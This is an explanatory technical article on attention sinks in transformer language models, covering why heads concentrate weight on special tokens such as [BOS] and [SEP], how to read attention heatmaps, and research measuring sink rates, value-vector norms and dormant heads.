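# Attention sinks: why transformer heads put most of their weight on special tokens, and how to read attention plots that show it

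## What does an attention heatmap show?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from most other tokens in a transformer, regardless of its meaning. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation. Its main operation, attention, carries information from one word of a text to another. For every pair of words, it computes a number for how heavily one word counts when the network updates its representation of the other, and researchers plot these numbers as heatmaps. Vaswani and colleagues inspected them and considered it a side benefit of the design that many of the patterns seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

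In many plots, the most conspicuous feature is a dark vertical stripe over a separator, a beginning-of-text marker or a comma. *BOS Summary* (2026) traces the formal description of this phenomenon to work on streaming language models, which process text as it keeps arriving. The stripe's meaning depends on what the plotted numbers are, and they are only one of several quantities the network computes.

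### Tokens, including the ones nobody typed

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. A common word is usually one token, while longer or rarer words are split into pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words, and about 8% of the words in the study's data were split this way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting attention, shows "interpretability" split into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 split into "1" and "776". So the rows and columns of a heatmap are often fragments of words.

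Preprocessing also adds special tokens, which are not part of the original text. BERT's input starts with [CLS] and has a [SEP] after each text, so a pair of paragraphs becomes [CLS], first paragraph, [SEP], second paragraph, [SEP]. GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, often have a single beginning-of-sequence token, [BOS], at the front. Of the five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), three have tokenizers that add [BOS]. In the other two, the first token is the first piece of the text.

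### One head, step by step

Attention happens in units called heads. A head takes the vector $x_i$ of each token $i$ and multiplies it by three matrices, whose entries the model learned in training, to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query and the key serve only to set the weights, and the value is what the head passes on. To work out how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, component by component, and adds up the products (the dot product). It divides the sum by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key:

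$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a manageable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 components a typical score before division would be around 8 in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that much larger scores make the gradients in the next step, the signals that drive training, almost vanish. Some papers, including Clark and colleagues', omit the factor when they write the formula.

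The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of token $i$ into its attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}$$

In a made-up head with the input "[BOS] The cat sat", the token "sat" has a score of 3.69 with [BOS], 0 with "The", 2.01 with "cat" and 0.41 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 40, 1, 7.5 and 1.5, which add up to 50. Dividing each by 50 gives weights of 0.80, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.03.

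Exponentials are always positive and the weights always sum to 1, so a head's weights add up to 1 even if no token in the text is relevant to "sat". The softmax also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores above, or subtracting 20, leaves the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.80 on [BOS] therefore means that [BOS] scored about 1.7 higher than "cat", the runner-up, not that it matched "sat" strongly in any absolute sense.

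With the weights in hand, the head adds up the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

For "sat" that is 0.80 times the value of [BOS], plus 0.02 times the value of "The", plus 0.15 times the value of "cat", plus 0.03 times its own. A last matrix, $W_O$, converts the result back to the size of the token's original vector. Since multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, the output of the head splits cleanly into one term per token:

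$$W_O\, o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$ to token $i$. The size of this contribution depends on both the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the length of the vector $W_O v_j$, which can vary.

### Many heads and one running sum

Each layer of a transformer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The original design had 8 heads per layer. The BERT model that Clark and colleagues examined has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence produces 144 heatmaps, which can look very different from one another. Part of the plots' appeal is that some heads show patterns a linguist would recognise. In the head that Clark and colleagues label 8-10, direct objects attend most to their verb in 86.8% of cases, while always choosing the word two places to the left is right in 40.0%. They excluded [CLS] and [SEP] from this comparison, and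 say that doing so makes little difference to the score for most heads.

The heads in a layer do not use one another's results. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the same as giving each head its own $W_O$ and summing the results. The layer then adds that sum to the token's existing vector. A feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately, adds its own output, and the next attention layer starts from the total. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. (Their account sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models also apply.) Because heads add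 to the vector rather than replacing it, a head with a tiny output leaves the vector almost unchanged.

Because of the residual stream, the labels on a heatmap also don't fully describe what a head attends to. In a late layer, the head computes the key and value for a column labeled "cat" from the vector at that position, which by then holds whatever earlier heads moved there. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in the unrelated phrase "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head seems to link places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight dropped to 0.08.

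### The causal mask

In BERT every token can attend to every other, in both directions. GPT-style models work differently, and according to *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on text retrieval, most modern language models share their decoder-only design. They learn by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. If a token could draw on the tokens after it, the model could copy the answer. The causal mask rules this out. It is a table $M$ with an entry for each pair of positions, $-\infty$ where $j$ comes after $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and the head adds it to the scores before the softmax. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation reads

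$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The exponential of $-\infty$ is 0, so every later token gets a weight of exactly 0 and the earlier ones share the full unit.

The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its one weight is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the scores. No other token contributes to its vector, so a [BOS] at the front has the same vector at a given layer whatever text follows it. It is also the only token that all the others can attend to, because tokens can't attend to anything after them.

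### Reading the plot

A heatmap draws the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of one head on one input as a grid, usually with darker cells for larger weights. The attending token is the row and the attended token is the column. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, stores its patterns in the matching order: TransformerLens' *Main Demo Notebook* gives the head first, then the destination position (the token that receives information), then the source (the token it comes from). For the made-up head on "[BOS] The cat sat", the full grid is:

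| Attending token (row) | [BOS] | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [BOS] | 1 | – | – | – |
| The | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| cat | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| sat | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The dashes come from the causal mask, which gives plots of GPT-style models their triangular shape. Each row sums to 1 because it is the output of one softmax. The columns don't have to sum to 1, and here the [BOS] column adds up to 3.55 and the "sat" column to 0.03. Other viewers display the same weights differently. Clark and colleagues drew lines between words, darker for larger weights. HeadVis shows the running text and colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any token. All four tokens here would look strongly coloured in HeadVis, and the reader would have to hover over them to see that their largest weights all go to [BOS].

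This head's heatmap has a clear vertical stripe down the first column. If each token attended to the one before it, the plot would show a diagonal line, and if the head linked verbs to their subjects, it would show scattered dark cells. The weights also show a trace of grammar, since "sat" gives "cat" 0.15, five times what it gives itself, but that cell is faint next to the 0.80 beside it.

The first column can mislead, because the causal mask darkens it even in a head with no preference. In a four-token example, a head that spread its weight evenly would give [BOS] 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 down the rows, which already looks a little like a stripe. By row 128 the even share is below 0.01, whereas the column of a real sink stays dark to the bottom of the plot. BERT has no causal mask, yet by Clark and colleagues' count [SEP] takes over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, where an even spread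 would give it around 1/64. The stripe can also appear without a special token, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds sinks at the first position in models that have no BOS token.

The heatmap shows the head's attention weights but not its values or $W_O$, so two equally dark cells can stand for contributions of very different sizes. In the made-up head, [BOS] is an attention sink because "The", "cat" and "sat" all give it at least 0.80 of their attention, although they have nothing in common that would call for it. The heatmap doesn't show whether that weight moves anything useful into their vectors or whether [BOS] is, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, an outlet for "surplus attention" that the softmax forces the head to put somewhere.

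## Which tokens collect the attention, and in how many heads?

In BERT, different tokens collect the attention at different depths. In GPT-style models, the sink is mostly the first token. Nearly every head has this sink in several well-known GPT-style models, but some open models from 2025 and 2026 have almost no heads with one.

### BERT: special tokens first, then punctuation

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. For each of the model's 144 heads, they averaged the share of attention that went to each type of token. Heads favour [CLS] in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the deepest layers. Together these tokens often get more than half of a head's attention. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] gets more than 30 times the attention it would get if attention were spread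 evenly.

A second BERT model, which Google trained on lowercased text, has a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues guess that [CLS] and [SEP] stand out because they are in every input and are never among the words hidden for BERT to guess during training, and that periods and commas stand out because they are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

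Four heads instead put over half of their attention on the previous token, and five put over half on the next token. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so broadly that no single word typically gets more than 10%.

These figures describe BERT before fine-tuning, the further training on one task that users usually gave it. The stripes survive fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT of the same size on seven language tasks and sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five classes: vertical stripes, diagonals, a mix of the two, blocks (attention that stays within one of two sentences) and heterogeneous (no fixed structure). Vertical stripes made up 30% of the sample. They then trained an image classifier on these labels and applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task. It put between 32% and 61%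 of the maps in the heterogeneous class, depending on the task. They treat this share as an upper bound on the heads that might capture more than neighbouring words and separators. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, summarises the result as less than half of the heads, which is too low for the task with 61%.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of the stripes to fall on meaningful words, so they measured each head's attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations. After fine-tuning, a few heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. In all seven tasks, attention shifted from [CLS] in earlier layers to [SEP] in later ones. They did not measure attention to periods and commas, so their results don't test Clark and colleagues' finding that heads in the deepest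 layers attend to punctuation.

The input also seems to matter in BERT. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports that the average attention on [CLS] and on [SEP] stays between 0 and 0.10 across the layers when the input is program code, compared with 0 to 0.6 for ordinary language. The study divides the attention on a token by the number of times it occurs, but this would only halve the figure for an input with two [SEP]s, which is too little to explain the gap.

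### GPT-style models: the first token

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. Some heads gave it over 97%, while heads in the first few layers gave it little. Other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when nothing else was relevant. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis because it interfered with their search for grammatical patterns.

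Their sentences averaged only 27.7 tokens, and the causal mask raises the first token's share of attention in short texts. Even so, a head that spread its attention evenly over a 28-token sentence would give the first token only 14% of the total, about a quarter of the 57%. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found a similar share, 52%, in the larger GPT2-Medium. It also found that the first token got the largest weight 76% of the time, counting every token in every head.

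The term "attention sink" came later. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues showed that large language models give a large share of attention to the initial tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Gu, Pang and colleagues credit them with the observation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Xiao and colleagues had plotted individual heads, but a model can have a thousand of them, so Gu and colleagues looked for a single number to summarize them.

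### The sink rate

Gu and colleagues first compute, for head $h$ in layer $l$, the average weight that the $T$ tokens of a text give the first token:

$$a^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1}$$

They count the head as having a sink if this average is above a threshold $\varepsilon$. The sink rate is the share of such heads among all $L \times H$ heads of the model, where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer:

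$$\mathrm{Sink}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right]$$

$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first column of the made-up head on "[BOS] The cat sat" averages 0.89, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the head counts.

Gu and colleagues apply that threshold to 100 texts of 64 tokens each and average the results. The table gives these averages as percentages of heads. The last column is for versions of the same models that developers trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

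| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | Natural text, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.7 | – | 90.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 98.9 |

Most heads still have a sink when the text is made of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, with no grammar or meaning. When the text is one token repeated 64 times, the sink rate of the Mistral and LLaMA models falls to 0. Gu and colleagues also compared the 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training data, and found almost no difference between them, so the sensitivity to input that the code study reports for BERT does not show up here. Chat training changed the rate by less than one point in three of the four models. Mistral-7B lost nine points, which is hard to call insignificant, although Gu and colleagues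 describe the effect on the four models together that way.

Small models can have sinks too. Pythia-14M has them, and it has only 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 500 times fewer than the 7B models in the table. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models, and larger models tended to have more sinks in only one of them, Pythia.

### What the rate depends on

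The rate depends on the threshold because each head either passes it or doesn't. A head that gives the first token 0.31 of its attention on average counts as much as one that gives it 0.95, and a head at 0.29 doesn't count. So the 99% for LLaMA3-8B means that the first token gets more than 30% of the attention on average in nearly every head, not that it gets 99% of the attention.

The rate also depends on the length of the text, partly because the causal mask darkens the top of the first column in any head, and those rows raise the average more in a short text. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a first-column average of 0.52 on four tokens, enough to count as a sink, but only 0.29 on ten tokens and 0.07 on 64.

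A head that prefers the first token can drop below the threshold too, because every additional token adds a term to the denominator of the softmax. Suppose the first token's score is always 3 higher than those of the other tokens, which all tie. Since the exponential of 3 is about 20, the token at position $n$ gives the first token a weight of about $20/(20 + n - 1)$, which is 0.24 at position 64 and 0.01 at position 2,048. Averaged over the whole text, the weight on the first token is about 0.45 for 64 tokens and 0.05 for 2,048, so the same head is well above the threshold on the shorter text and far below it on the longer one.

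Gu and colleagues saw the rate fall with length in real models, and faster at higher thresholds. They write that there is no principled way to pick the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but still gives a result that changes little with length, and they use the same length whenever they compare models.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) instead leaves out the first 16 tokens when averaging, which removes most of the mask's effect. It counts a layer as having formed a sink once at least half of the layer's heads pass 0.3. By this definition, the layer where the sink first appears can vary with the text. In Alibaba's Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others.

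### Open models since 2024

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the newest model in Gu and colleagues' table dates from 2024. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) measured 11 open-weight models. They kept the threshold of 0.3 but used texts of 2,048 tokens, with 20 prompts that included stories, code and mathematics. They also report the average attention weight from the other tokens to the first one.

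| Model | Sink rate (%) | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 83.5 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80.1 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 0.41 |
| Gemma2-9B | 54.2 | 0.40 |
| Gemma2-2B | 46.4 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.6 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 27.1 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 0.03 |

The Llama figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text reports 86 to 90% for Llama 3, so they are uncertain by several points. They also can't be compared directly with the 99% for LLaMA3-8B, because they were measured on texts 32 times longer. Even so, the sinks in the Llama models are very strong. In Llama 3.1-8B, later tokens' attention to the first token averages 0.59, compared with less than 0.004 if a head spread its attention evenly over 2,048 tokens.

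By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the two Qwen3.5 models have almost no first-token sinks, so a heatmap of one of their heads is much less likely to have a dark first column. Both families use modified attention mechanisms. Each head in GPT-OSS-20B has an extra learned slot, not tied to any token, that can take up attention, and Qwen3.5 uses what its developers call gated attention.

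Part of the difference between models comes from how far back their heads can attend. In half of GPT-OSS-20B's layers, a token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, most tokens in those layers can't attend to the first token, so its average weight can't be more than about 0.06 and none of these heads can pass the threshold. The windows don't fully explain the model's low rate, because even if all of the 2.9% of heads that pass were in the other layers, they would be fewer than 6% of the heads there. Gemma3-4B has windows of 1,024 tokens in some of its layers, which makes a high rate harder to reach at this length but not impossible.

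*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) raises a related problem with hybrid models, which replace the softmax in most of their layers with a cheaper operation called linear attention. Linear layers produce no weights over positions to measure, so a hybrid's average attention on sinks can be low just because the average leaves out three quarters of the layers. The paper describes a planned test of Kimi K3, an open-weight hybrid, in which the values for each layer will be published next to any average. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, but Park and colleagues found rates near zero in every layer they could measure, so its low average doesn't mask high rates in a few of those layers.

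Sink strength also varies with depth within a model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* measured Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found the strongest [BOS] sinks concentrated in the deeper layers of all three. Llama also has strong ones in its early layers. The heads with the strongest sinks kept their focus on [BOS] as the text grew longer, unlike the idealised head with the fixed score. Qwen2.5 is unusual in that its sink rate jumps up and down between consecutive layers, as Park and colleagues found. A plot of a single late-layer head in Llama is therefore likely to show a stripe in the first column, but in Qwen2.5 the stripe depends heavily on the layer chosen.

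### Sinks at later positions

The sink rate covers only the first token, but sinks also form at other positions, both in BERT, at separators and commas, and in GPT-style models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the 11th token becomes a sink along with the first. In DeepSeek-14B, which the company DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5, the first three tokens are all sinks. One is [BOS], and the other two come from the chat template, the fixed markup around each message.

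Wong and colleagues call these primary sinks, because they appear at the same early layer as the [BOS] sink and last for the rest of the network. They also describe secondary sinks, which start much later, draw less attention than [BOS], and fade after 2 to 22 layers. In one text they gave DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Because of the causal mask, a secondary sink's stripe in a heatmap starts partway down, at the token's own row, so a plot of the first hundred tokens would miss all three.

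Wong and colleagues first looked for secondary sinks by finding high attention weights. They noticed that the vectors of the sink tokens pointed in almost the same direction as the vector of [BOS], and from then on they counted tokens by that similarity. Their totals are therefore counts of vectors that resemble [BOS], which is slightly different from counting dark columns in an attention plot.

They ran this test on 11 model families, using solutions to competition mathematics problems that DeepSeek-14B had written. Across 30 solutions, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B had no secondary sinks, while Qwen3-4B had 105 and Qwen3-32B had 33,727. Further training on mathematics raised the number from 7 in Qwen2-7B to 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B. The researchers suggest that secondary sinks may support stronger reasoning, but they did not test whether removing the sinks makes a model reason worse. They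 also do not explain why some families have no secondary sinks.

Most of the tokens that collect the attention carry little meaning on their own. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of the secondary sinks are line breaks, 14% are the digit 1, 10% are the digit 0 and 4% are commas. Mathematical solutions are full of digits and line breaks, so these shares don't show that the model is more likely to use those tokens as sinks than others. The list might well be different for an ordinary essay.

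According to *BOS Summary*, image models also have sinks. It describes similar tokens with unusually long vectors in vision transformers. In models that combine images with text, it describes sinks on image patches that carry little information.

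## Is attending to a special token a way for a head to do nothing?

In BERT's middle layers, more than half of the attention goes to [SEP], a marker with no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues suggested that this attention works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. On their account, a head's function applies only to some tokens. For the others, the softmax still forces the head to put its weight somewhere, so the head puts it on [SEP], which leaves the token's vector almost unchanged.

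Attending to [SEP] lets a head do nothing only if [SEP] contributes very little to the head's output despite its large weight. Clark and colleagues did not measure that contribution, and they offered the idea as speculation with some indirect evidence.

### Evidence from weights and gradients

*What Does BERT Look At?* first considers a rival explanation, in which [SEP] collects a summary of its paragraph and other tokens attend to [SEP] to read it. But [SEP] would have to attend to the paragraph's words to build that summary, and more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

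[CLS] gathers information from many tokens. During training, BERT uses its final vector to judge whether the second paragraph really follows the first. In the last layer, the entropy of [CLS]'s attention, which measures how widely it spreads, averages 3.89 nats, the same as an even split over about 49 tokens. [SEP]'s attention does not spread this widely. The remaining tenth of its attention could carry information, since the residual stream keeps whatever each head adds, so [SEP] might still gather information, though this is unlikely.

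Head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, fits the no-op idea well. In the plots, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. A preposition can't be a direct object, so the head has no verb to link it to. Clark and colleagues base this on reading examples. The head's 86.8% accuracy isn't evidence either way, because they excluded [SEP] when they computed it.

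They also tested the idea with gradients. For each attention weight, they computed how fast BERT's loss on its word-guessing task (the error that training reduces) would change if the weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for weights on [SEP] are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

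That conclusion is a bit too strong. A head's output for token $i$ is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$, so the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token $i$. The product is close to zero if $W_O v_j$ is very short, as the no-op idea requires. It is also close to zero if $W_O v_j$ is long but points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or if the loss hardly depends on this head at all, whichever token it attends to.

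The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone, whereas in a real head any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to another token. If a small amount $\delta$ moves from [SEP] to token $k$, the loss changes by about

$$\delta \, g_i \cdot \left( W_O v_k - W_O v_{\mathrm{SEP}} \right)$$

The [SEP] part of this is tiny, but the part for token $k$ may not be. So the result doesn't show that BERT would do just as well if its heads spread their spare attention over the words. It also covers only small changes. Lowering a weight from 0.80 to 0.75 might not change the loss, while lowering it to 0 might raise the loss a lot, for instance if later layers rely on a vector that [SEP] always adds.

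### The length of the contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured what Clark and colleagues had inferred. They write the vector that token $j$ offers to the sum as

$$f(x_j) = W_O \left( W_V x_j + b_V \right)$$

where $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. The head's output for token $i$ is then the sum of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ over all tokens $j$. The size of one term is its norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Since an attention weight is never negative, it can move outside the norm:

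$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

A heatmap shows only the attention weights. These would rank the contributions correctly if every $f(x_j)$ in a head had the same length, but in BERT the lengths vary. Their standard deviation is 22% of their mean in the average head, and they range from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head, the fourth in layer 2.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia sequences, which averaged 122 tokens. [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas stood out by attention weight, as Clark and colleagues had found, but their contribution norms were generally small.

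They then computed the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector, which ranges from −1 (the larger the weight, the shorter the vector) to 1 (the larger the weight, the longer the vector). It was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The value for [SEP] comes from almost 35 million weight-vector pairs across all 144 heads. This strong negative correlation means that [SEP]'s vector tends to be shortest where it gets the most attention, rather than being equally short everywhere.

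Common words in general have short vectors, though, not just sinks. Over BERT's whole vocabulary, the correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length is 0.75, with rarer words having longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight is only 0.06. The period and the comma are the second and third most frequent entries in the vocabulary, and [SEP] is the 28th of about 30,000, so their vectors may be short partly because these tokens are common.

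The made-up head from the first section shows how the two factors combine. For "sat", it gave [BOS] 0.80 of its attention. Suppose that the vectors $W_O v_j$ have lengths of 0.1, 1, 3 and 1, which are also invented:

| Token | Weight from "sat" | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Contribution norm | Share of the summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [BOS] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 14% |
| The | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 3% |
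| cat | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 | 78% |
| sat | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 5% |

The token with 80% of the weight supplies about 14% of the summed norms, and "cat", a faint cell on the heatmap, supplies most of the rest. (The shares ignore direction. Contributions that point in opposite directions partly cancel, so the summed norm of 0.58 is an upper limit on the length of the output.)

On "sat", this head still passes on information from "cat", and the attention on [BOS] mainly weakens it. Without [BOS], the other three weights would grow to 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15 so that they summed to 1, and the contribution of "cat" would be 2.25 instead of 0.45. In general, if a sink with a value of zero takes a share $s$ of the attention, the head's output is $1 - s$ times what it would be without the sink. The head is much closer to a no-op on "The", which gives 0.90 to [BOS] and 0.10 to itself, because the norms add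 up to only 0.19.

### First tokens in GPT-style models

The first token in GPT-style models also gets a high attention weight but has a short value vector. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that this vector is much shorter than the average value vector of the other tokens.

Gu and colleagues also gave the heads a real no-op. They trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, in which every head had one extra learned key that was tied to no token. They fixed this key's value at zero, so attending to it adds nothing to the head's output. After training, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. In the ordinary version, 18% of heads had a first-token sink. The two models predicted text about equally well, with validation losses of 3.72 and 3.73. When the extra key's value was instead fixed at a vector with norm 20, at most 1.5% of heads had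 a sink on it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the value and the attention moved in response.

The value vectors of ordinary first tokens are small but not zero. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the length of the sink's value vector with that of a typical value vector in the same head, across five Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. The median ratio fell between 0.05 and 0.30. If a head puts a weight of 0.80 on the sink and 0.20 on ordinary tokens, the sink supplies 17% of the summed weighted lengths at a ratio of 0.05, but 55% at 0.30.

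Mudarisov and colleagues also sorted heads by which token most often contributes the most to the head's output, counting both attention weight and value vector. In some of the models, the most common type was heads where that token is the sink. Such a head can still have a small output, because almost all of its attention goes to the sink and the sink's value vector is short, but that output comes largely from the sink.

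The remainder also doesn't look like noise, because it tends to point slightly away from the other tokens' values, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models. (A cosine of 0 would mean the directions are unrelated.) A head with a strong sink therefore adds a short vector with a consistent direction, and the vector's size doesn't determine whether the rest of the network uses it.

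### Heads that are dormant on some inputs

The no-op idea also implies that a head should attend to the sink on some inputs and perform its usual computation on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head active for a token if it adds a lot to that token's vector, and dormant if it adds very little.

They first built a task in which they knew when a head should have nothing to do. Each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, and each character after it is usually drawn according to how often it follows the previous one in a sample of Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". A feed-forward layer can learn the ordinary transitions because they depend only on the current character, but copying requires attention to an earlier one.

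In a transformer with a single layer and a single head, the head learned to attend to the preceding character at each of three trigger characters. At all other characters, it attended to the beginning-of-sequence token, which had the smallest value vector. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, but the other predictions were as good as before. When they removed the feed-forward layer instead, the other predictions fell to near-random levels, while copying after triggers still worked much better than chance. So in this small model, the head does attend to the special token when its output doesn't matter to the prediction.

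Guo and colleagues' main example from a real language model is head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B, counting from 0. It attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output barely changed the model's loss on Wikipedia but raised it significantly on GitHub. They chose this head because it is easy to describe when the head is active. They report that many other heads also change with the text, but in ways that are harder to interpret.

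This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink rate is almost the same across 17 kinds of text. The rate over all heads can stay constant while individual heads switch, provided that about as many become dormant as become active. Because heads switch, one that does useful work on code can look dormant in a heatmap made from a single Wikipedia paragraph.

### Removing the heads

If a head with a strong sink does nothing, removing it should not reduce the model's accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They scored heads in 12 ways, including the average attention to the first token, the length of the values and the length of the head's output. For each input, they zeroed the output of every head whose score passed a threshold, up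 to about 30% of the heads, and measured accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. The table gives the largest percentage of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original.

| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
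| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 |

The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat optimistic, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best score for each model after seeing the results. In 8 of the 14 models, that score was the length of the head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Attention weights don't always reveal an inactive head, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. Its output is then close to zero even though no sink appears on the first token.

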